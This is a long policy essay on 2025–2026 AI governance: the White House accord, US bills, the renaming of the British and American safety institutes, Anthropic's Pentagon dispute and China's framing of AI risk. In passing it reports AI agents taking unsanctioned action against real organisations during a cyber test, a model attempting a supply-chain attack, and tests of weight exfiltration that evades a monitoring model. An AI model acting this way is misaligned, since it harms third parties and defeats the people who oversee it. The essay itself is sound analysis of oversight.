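On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" post, the heads of the leading companies met Trump and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

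The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which is why the phrase later appeared in the title of a chip export rule.

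Officials have kept working on the accord, though a pact without penalties can easily come to nothing. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, citing Semafor). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord gives nobody the power to step in if a company ignores an alarming finding from an auditor.

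Anthropic also tried to influence Congress by passing lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has long argued that a leading company has influence in Washington and can use it to press for strong rules. Hashim objects that when lawmakers were finally willing to listen, the company asked for less than a Republican congressman had already proposed.

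### Three stronger bills

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

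Schiff's bill requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the licensing that the June order disclaimed. Trahan's bill is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for the checking.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. The timing matters to people who fear loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a model it never releases. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as breaking into another company's network.

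Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban AI research done entirely by AI, which *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as the most likely way to lose control. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, the year after Anthropic's Jack Clark expects fully self-improving AI. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which would cover part of the gap.

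*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, quotes the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a California Democrat, talks about public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, says that companies should show they have done their homework and that Utah should keep the right to set its own safeguards. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. The sponsors say very little about extinction, and none of them mentions China.

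Beyer does consider rivals when he discusses weapons, though he evidently doesn't apply that reasoning to every rule about AI. In May he told a conference that if American weapons needed a human in the loop and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese ones would win "every time".

Schiff's tone had changed by December. In September he had opened with warnings about the future of society, but his release on the MONITOR Act, distributed by Targeted News Service, opens with "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. At an event in September, Trahan argued against the security frame itself, saying her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

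| Measure | How its backers described the danger | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, June | Hacking and theft by adversaries | Invites companies to share models with the government early | Signed, voluntary |
| White House accord, September | Little about danger, more about trust and self-policing | Outside auditors and board oversight | Signed, no legal force |
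| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Agents hacking public systems | Energy Department tests, including for loss of control | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Catastrophic risk | Independent checks and power to block a model, without binding safety standards | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Extinction and rogue agents in September, "most dangerous" AI in December | Approval before release | Not passed |
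| SAFE AI Act | Public safety, infrastructure, national security, models escaping tests | Government testing before any use, limits on speed, liability | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act suggests that politicians can support limits on American developers without first hearing about China. But sponsors risk little by proposing a bill, and one Republican backer is far from a majority.

### What the elections changed

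The Democrats won the House in November, so from January Johnson and the others who kept AI bills off the calendar in September will no longer decide what the House votes on. Before the election, Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, privately asked Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan committee on AI if they won.

Obernolte and Trahan's original bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off safety advocates and some Democrats. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte isn't formally on the revised bill, possibly because of this change, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

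But Trump is still president, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can't pass them without Republicans. Some Republicans are looking for their own position on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Lieu's partner on the kill switch bill, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

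### Framing, events or alarm

The order came about two months after Mythos, while none of the bills that gained support in September has passed. This might suggest that security language gets modest measures signed quickly, while plain talk of extinction leads to bold proposals but no law.

The accord undermines this comparison. It came about three weeks after the first warnings from the companies' staff, a shorter gap than the one between Mythos and the order. Trump accepted both the accord and the order, which are voluntary, but resisted binding measures in both episodes. The order moved faster than the bills mostly because a president can sign a document in an afternoon, while Congress takes longer to pass a law. The September campaign also wasn't purely about extinction, since Hawley, Blumenthal and the coalition all used security arguments.

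The best rival explanation is that officials were persuaded by seeing what AI systems could do. Advocates had warned them about AI and national security for years, in the officials' own vocabulary, but by Bullock's account the administration dismissed such risks until a model with obvious hacking abilities appeared. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about agents that had already hacked websites. Solender's broader point that big bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises also supports this view. His examples include the infrastructure and semiconductor acts that Congress passed after the pandemic.

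Hacking ability alone can't explain why the White House scrutinised Anthropic's expansion of access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Yet Kahn reports that the White House did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to a wider group of partners. Possible reasons are that Anthropic had announced its model as a danger, that Mythos came first, and that the administration was on bad terms with Anthropic.

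The September warnings also seem to have had an effect beyond that of the incidents. The FRONTIER and kill switch bills had been before Congress since July, and Solender credits the warnings with reviving them. Whatever the framing, the warnings were more believable coming from employees with careers and shares at stake than they would have been from a campaign group.

Events and warnings got AI onto the agenda, but they didn't determine what the government would do about it. In May, people who had all heard about Mythos variously wanted drug-style licensing, compulsory tests, voluntary tests or no action. A few phone calls influenced the president's choice at least as much as anyone's description of the problem did. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the White House has no reliable process for settling such disagreements. Without one, being able to call the president matters more than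 framing the problem well.

Agencies need little persuading when the danger is plainly a security matter. In early December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to encryption standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about them. As with Mythos, the government moved first to protect its own systems. It is much less clear which agency would react that fast to evidence that a company was losing control of an unreleased model.

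## Which risks drop out when AI is treated as a security matter

Britain and the United States each have a government body that could look for signs of a company losing control of its models. In 2025, both governments removed "safety" from the body's name. Critics of the security frame expect governments that adopt it to study hackers and weapons and neglect everything else. The renamings provide a fairly direct test of this prediction, because officials described the work before and after, and the British institute publishes much of its work.

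### What the British institute was told to study

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for the first tests:

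- help that models could give to attackers, for example in cybercrime, biology or chemistry;
- harm to society, including biased output, discrimination and loss of privacy;
- the strength of the safeguards on models;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving an operator or copying itself.

Security was part of the job from the start. The minister's foreword also warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, but labour was not one of the four areas.

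Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It does not mention loss of control, although in it Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change".

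Ten days later, Kyle (2025) returned to the risk that the press release had left out. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country couldn't ignore this. He also explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought that Britain had stopped worrying about loss of control.

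AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, still covers loss of control, under autonomous systems, one of the six kinds of risk it lists. AISI researchers had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it.

AISI's posts since then include tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants for alignment research, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. The same month, it published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks, which it ran with a government unit on the future of work.

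Bias did drop out, but AISI may never have done much work on it. None of the titles and summaries in its list of posts mentions bias, either before or after the institute was renamed in February 2025, though a report on a new model may cover subjects that its title and summary leave out. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the renaming that the focus had been on security from the start, and the early posts support his account. The renaming seems to have confirmed a choice the staff had already made.

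### What the American institute was told to study

The American institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had begun changing its vocabulary before the renaming. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reports that a new agreement for the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In it, NIST asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The agreement also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from.

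On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not mention loss of control, discrimination or jobs. The word "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to include, because that risk was still mostly a forecast in mid-2025.

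Several of CAISI's other tasks concern competition. Lutnick told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, and to help ensure American dominance of technical standards. He also complained that earlier officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. The American change was therefore at least as much a shift towards industry as towards security, and the security framing does not fully explain why some risks were dropped.

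One of CAISI's tasks, looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, comes close to addressing loss of control. Detecting hidden behaviour is much the same problem whether a Chinese programmer put it in the model or it emerged by accident in an American company's training. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to evaluate American models, but he asked for this search only in foreign ones.

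Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. According to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later organised the coalition letter to the Senate, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission".

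CAISI's later work provides evidence for both sides. It tested DeepSeek's models, and in July 2026 it joined AISI in testing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both efforts fit Lutnick's statement. But the Action Plan of July 2025 also called for research on controlling AI systems. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its group of outside partners and refocused it on innovation and adoption. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) still lists a task group on "Bias Effects" alongside one on chemical and biological security.

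| Risk | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | AISI's publications since | United States, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Many tests | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Some studies, with details withheld | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the announcement, included in Kyle's letter | Tests, an oversight report, research grants | Missing |
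| Bias | Included | Ruled out | No post on the subject | Missing |
| Effects on work | In the foreword only | Missing | A pilot study of productivity | Missing |

The British record is strong evidence against the claim that a security mandate displaces work on loss of control. But the institute had been hiring people to study loss of control for more than a year before it was renamed, and they kept their jobs. A security body that started without such people might never have hired any.

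### Weaker tests for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute are concerned more with how much proof of safety governments demand than with which risks they study. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of "speculative 'existential' risks" to replace established safety engineering with weaker tests. They think this will leave the United States with unreliable military systems that an enemy can exploit, which makes weaker testing a mistake even for someone who cares only about beating China.

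One such standard is MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's guide to system safety. Engineers first list the ways a system could cause harm. They grade each hazard by severity, where a death counts as catastrophic, and by how likely it is over the system's life. A table combines the two grades into a class of risk, and a fatal failure that is likely to happen at some point in the system's life falls into the highest class. The engineers then try to remove or reduce the hazard. An official must accept any remaining risk in writing, and higher risks require a more senior official.

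Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, developed the other model. He proposed that a person's risk of dying from nuclear power should never exceed about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the risk of everyday life, and that designers should aim far lower. He thought engineers should calculate the risk and elected officials should decide whether the public would accept it. Starr had helped build the Hiroshima bomb as part of the Manhattan Project and worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why an arms race today should excuse anyone from the same discipline.

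Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers still use the old terms but no longer apply the threshold. "Red-teaming", for example, often means that people attack a model for a while and report what they find. If testers run 1,000 realistic trials and see no fatal failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the argument that a model is safe enough if it does as well as an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

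AISI's methods partly answer this. To map how people might lose control of AI, its researchers borrow two techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. System-theoretic process analysis looks for accidents that can happen even if no part breaks, because a controller has the wrong information or acts too late. AISI has therefore kept some of traditional engineering's methods but not its safety threshold, since it said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe.

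It would also be hard to set a threshold for a general-purpose model. MIL-STD-882 works best when engineers know what a system is for, and nobody has accident statistics for models that copy themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize this vagueness. Their argument is strongest when a model has a specific use, such as picking targets for the army, because engineers then know the task and can grade the hazards.

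The claim that talk of an AI race caused the decline is harder to establish. The Pentagon still had its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, when the paper was written, and companies might prefer quick, cheap tests in any political climate. But Pete Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed shows one powerful official reasoning the way the paper describes.

### What outsiders can't check

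Outside scientists need to see a test to judge it. AISI says in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and it gives no details of its biology and chemistry research. The hacking test that decides which models fall under the June 2026 order is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the pass mark is too high or whether a favoured company was treated leniently.

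Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would help someone who wanted to make one. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run certain tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Without secrecy, those tests might not happen.

The security label hasn't stopped the British institute from publishing either. In October 2026 it published two studies of AI models used in biology. It has also disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It then published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Secrecy is a bigger problem in the American arrangement of 2026, where an intelligence agency decides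 which models count.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to a security agency may have to accept the agency's view of what the AI is for. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

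Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Trump also banned Anthropic from the whole federal government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

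Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

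Anthropic told the court that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West would want a supplier to say, but the judges in the majority saw the limits on the model as the danger. They took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. They also accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it refused some tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Safety advocates want developers to be able to shut a model down, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require it, but a general relying on the model could see that ability as a weakness.

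The armed forces would have wanted unrestricted use of Claude regardless of what anyone in AI safety had said about China. An ordinary customer who disliked the terms would have bought from someone else, but Hegseth could do more because the law gives him special powers over threats to national security. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Few companies had talked more about national security than Anthropic, but this did not protect it when it refused a demand.

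On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, other companies will know what they risk by limiting military use of their AI.

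### Suspicion of Chinese scientists

Officials who see AI as a contest with China may start to see Chinese researchers as a danger. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney of Cambridge University argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril", the old racist fear that Asian peoples threaten the West, and treats the rivalry as a clash of civilisations. Her evidence is what people have said and written, so it can't show how much the rhetoric changes how people treat their colleagues.

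The China Initiative offers some evidence of that. The US Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and soon began investigating academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts as well. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

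The effects went well beyond the people charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The department ended the programme in February 2022. The official who closed it said that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception of bias, but that prosecutors would continue to pursue Chinese espionage.

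The programme covered many fields besides AI, and safety advocates had no part in starting it. It still matters for their plans because the extreme vetting Aschenbrenner wants would fall on a workforce that includes many Chinese nationals. Theft is a real problem, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets while he worked with Chinese firms. But if vetting turns into general suspicion, the United States will lose people who could have worked on making AI controllable, and some of them will do their research in China instead.

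### Distortion and selection

A government can neglect a risk through distortion, where it misunderstands the problem and its measure addresses the wrong risk, or through selection, where it deals with one real danger first and leaves others for later. Critics of the security frame often accuse governments of distortion but give evidence of selection.

The changes to the two institutes' mandates were mostly a selection of which risks to work on. AI-assisted hacking is a real danger, and Mythos has since shown how serious it is. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic looks more like distortion, at least on autonomous weapons, because when Anthropic warned that its model was unreliable, officials responded by treating the company as the threat. If the worry is loss of control, looking for hidden behaviour only in adversaries' models is also distortion.

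Focusing on one risk does less harm when the people studying it are free to follow up what they find. During a cyber test at AISI, the staff's agents attacked real organisations. The staff could investigate this as a failure of control because the institute already employed people who studied such failures. CAISI's staff could find the same behaviour in an American model, but Lutnick's statement gives them no clear instruction to pursue it.

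## How AI risk is framed in China, and what American rhetoric does there

Americans who fear losing control of AI can lobby Congress, sue a company, or resign from one and talk to reporters. Chinese scholars with the same fear mostly advise the party-state, using phrases its leaders have already approved. Proponents of the race argument assume that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first and would ignore these scholars or anyone else who urged caution. That assumption can be checked against China's official texts and its companies' statements.

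### The advisers

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the most eminent of these scholars. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He and Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The article, published in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

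Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and he can also publish in the party's own press. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue for the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, Peng and Zeng (2026) discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, mostly speaks to foreigners. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

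Concordia AI, a small Beijing organisation, connects these people with safety researchers abroad. It reports on Chinese AI safety work in English, and it helped the Shanghai AI Lab write a framework for dangerous models. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the lab has also developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's.

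Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, thinks this community has much less authority than two other parts of the government. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration are responsible for controlling information, data and social order. The planning and industry ministries are responsible for speed, mostly in getting AI into use. Lee works for a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, so Lee is not trying to play down the rivalry.

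### What the official texts let them argue

The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, best known for its goal of leading the world by 2030, also called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way. Xi Jinping used the same words in Shanghai nine years later. He compared AI to the thousand-li horse, a legendary animal that can cover hundreds of kilometres in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that without reins the horse could turn wild and escape human control.

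China's official doctrine is that development and security go together. An adviser who wants mandatory tests can therefore present them as a way to guide AI development, but the doctrine doesn't help anyone who wants to stop it.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. The initiative also opposed exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for American sanctions and export controls. An adviser can therefore recommend safety measures as a way for China to lead developing countries. In July 2026 China helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

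The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 ordered a system for overseeing AI safety, in one clause of a paragraph on public safety that also covers disasters, food, medicines and biological hazards. Advisers could then also argue that AI can cause emergencies and the state should prepare for them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. It infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That seems too strong, since planners list many things they don't expect, but the listing gives officials a reason to ask who would shut an AI system down, and how.

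The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 is mainly about adopting AI. The party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, published that October, endorsed the plan and listed AI, with nuclear technology and space, among the new fields in which China should build up its national security. By September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration's latest governance framework recognised loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats as risks. But the framework is guidance, and companies have more reason to worry about binding rules on political content, because breaking them can put a company out of business.

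The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop aims that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), appeared on the journal's website eleven days later and kept the passage, so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

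jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The warning is also one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan spends more space on unequal access to AI, and blames "individual countries" for stretching the idea of national security and imposing round after round of export controls. The essay's suggested starting points for cooperation are weather warnings, disease monitoring, disaster relief and other subjects that offend nobody. None of these would help with a model that had escaped its developers.

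In securitization theory's terms, Qing Yuan presents AI as a threat to humanity and criticises the United States for presenting it as a threat to one nation. The essay can express sincere concern about the danger and still serve China's campaign against export controls.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had described the danger differently two months earlier. His essay listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, by which he meant the risk that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more home-grown technology. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. Lee observes that when Xi calls for "human control" of AI, he doesn't specify which humans he means.

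The table sets out what each of these arguments can probably win, and where it falls short for someone who fears loss of control.

| Argument | Measures it supports | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and security go together | Testing, registration, technical standards | Gives no reason to stop a project that is going well |
| Political stability | Content rules, labels on AI-generated material | A model can give every approved answer and still deceive its testers |
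| Emergency management | Incident reports, drills, power to shut systems down | Assumes there will be time to respond |
| Employment | Retraining, limits on dismissals | Concerns how firms use AI, not how developers build it |
| Standing abroad | International bodies, aid, shared principles | China can earn the credit without restraining its own developers |

Some Chinese officials may also doubt that they could lose control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. A state that can do all this quickly has an advantage in containing an ordinary accident, but it would have less of one against a system that had copied itself to computers abroad or whose misbehaviour nobody had yet noticed.

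### Jobs as a matter of stability

Chinese officials worry about unemployment because it can lead to unrest, even though China has no independent unions to campaign against automation and no elections in which workers can vote out a government. The 2017 plan called for retraining and for research on how AI would change employment. Under the AI+ plan, officials are to assess the risks to jobs from uses of AI and steer investment towards uses that create work. In their proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, party leaders promised to monitor how new technology affects employment, and in January 2026 the labour ministry said it would issue a policy document on AI and jobs.

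Labour arbitrators have gone further than the planners. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau published as a model in December 2025, a company had switched to AI and dismissed a man who collected map data by hand. The law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances change in a major, unforeseeable way. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI didn't qualify because it was the company's own decision. Model cases guide later decisions without binding them, but this one gives Chinese workers a protection that the American disclosure laws don't.

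Neither the ruling nor the plans call for developers to slow down. The government wants smart devices and AI agents in use almost everywhere by 2030, and has told employers to soften the effects on workers. Anyone in Beijing who used job losses to argue for limits on frontier models would have to explain why retraining wasn't enough, much as Sanders had to connect layoffs with superintelligence.

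### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. He put this argument to a dozen specialists, who disagree about what China wants.

According to Sheehan, Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. The biggest Chinese AI policy of recent years promotes combining AI with manufacturing and scientific research. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets without training the world's best model. Sheehan says Americans judge each new result by whether it brings AGI closer, while Chinese leaders look at the same evidence without AGI in mind.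 Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also thinks Beijing's priority is spreading the use of AI.

Chan (2026) agrees in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers don't expect superintelligence soon. Zilan Qian, whose work Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI developing slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. She suggests that each country bases its expectations on what it already has, factories in China and chips in the United States. If she is right, Chinese expectations could change once the country has more chips.

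The companies give a different impression. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to building AGI. Moonshot, another leading developer, has the same goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most observers believe. Lee adds that China's armed forces show little interest in restraint in their published doctrine.

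Most of this evidence is compatible, because some of it concerns the Chinese state, whose plans are about adoption, and some concerns Chinese companies, several of which want AGI. In 2026 China and the United States were in a race in the sense that companies in both countries were trying to build AGI as fast as their chips and money allowed. Neither government had a crash programme to build superintelligence, so they were not in a race between state projects like the one that built the atomic bomb.

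Advocates use the word for both. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate the world, which evidence about companies doesn't establish. But the companies' goals are enough to support the narrower claim that Chinese developers would keep working during an American pause.

Even so, Chinese developers might not overtake America during a pause. Chorzempa describes them as fast followers who leave hard alignment and security problems to the Americans and expect to build on the results. A follower that learns from American releases would probably slow down too if those releases stopped, at least until it had caught up. Relying on American work is also dangerous, because a company that expects to borrow someone else's safety work has less reason to do its own.

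Sheehan accepts that the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that passing some threshold would give China a decisive strategic advantage. By his account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes that if China had superintelligence, it could disable American nuclear forces and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. Bessent later spoke for the United States about its AI talks with China.

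### How American words sound in Beijing

Samm Sacks of New America says that the AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, hurt people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is plausible, because an adviser who wants a company to spend three months on tests has to explain why China should wait while the United States says it is racing for dominance.

She is a single source and was not one of the Chinese advisers. Outsiders can't see what the advisers said in private or which proposals they dropped. In public, Chinese officials kept talking about safety. They announced a global action plan for AI governance in Shanghai three days after the White House published its own, according to China Media Project. They had surely prepared it earlier, so it can't show that the American line did no harm. The Cyberspace Administration's work on loss of control and the Qiushi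 essay came more than a year later and are evidence against lasting damage. The anecdote is therefore good evidence that some Chinese advocates found the American line unhelpful, but not that it changed a policy.

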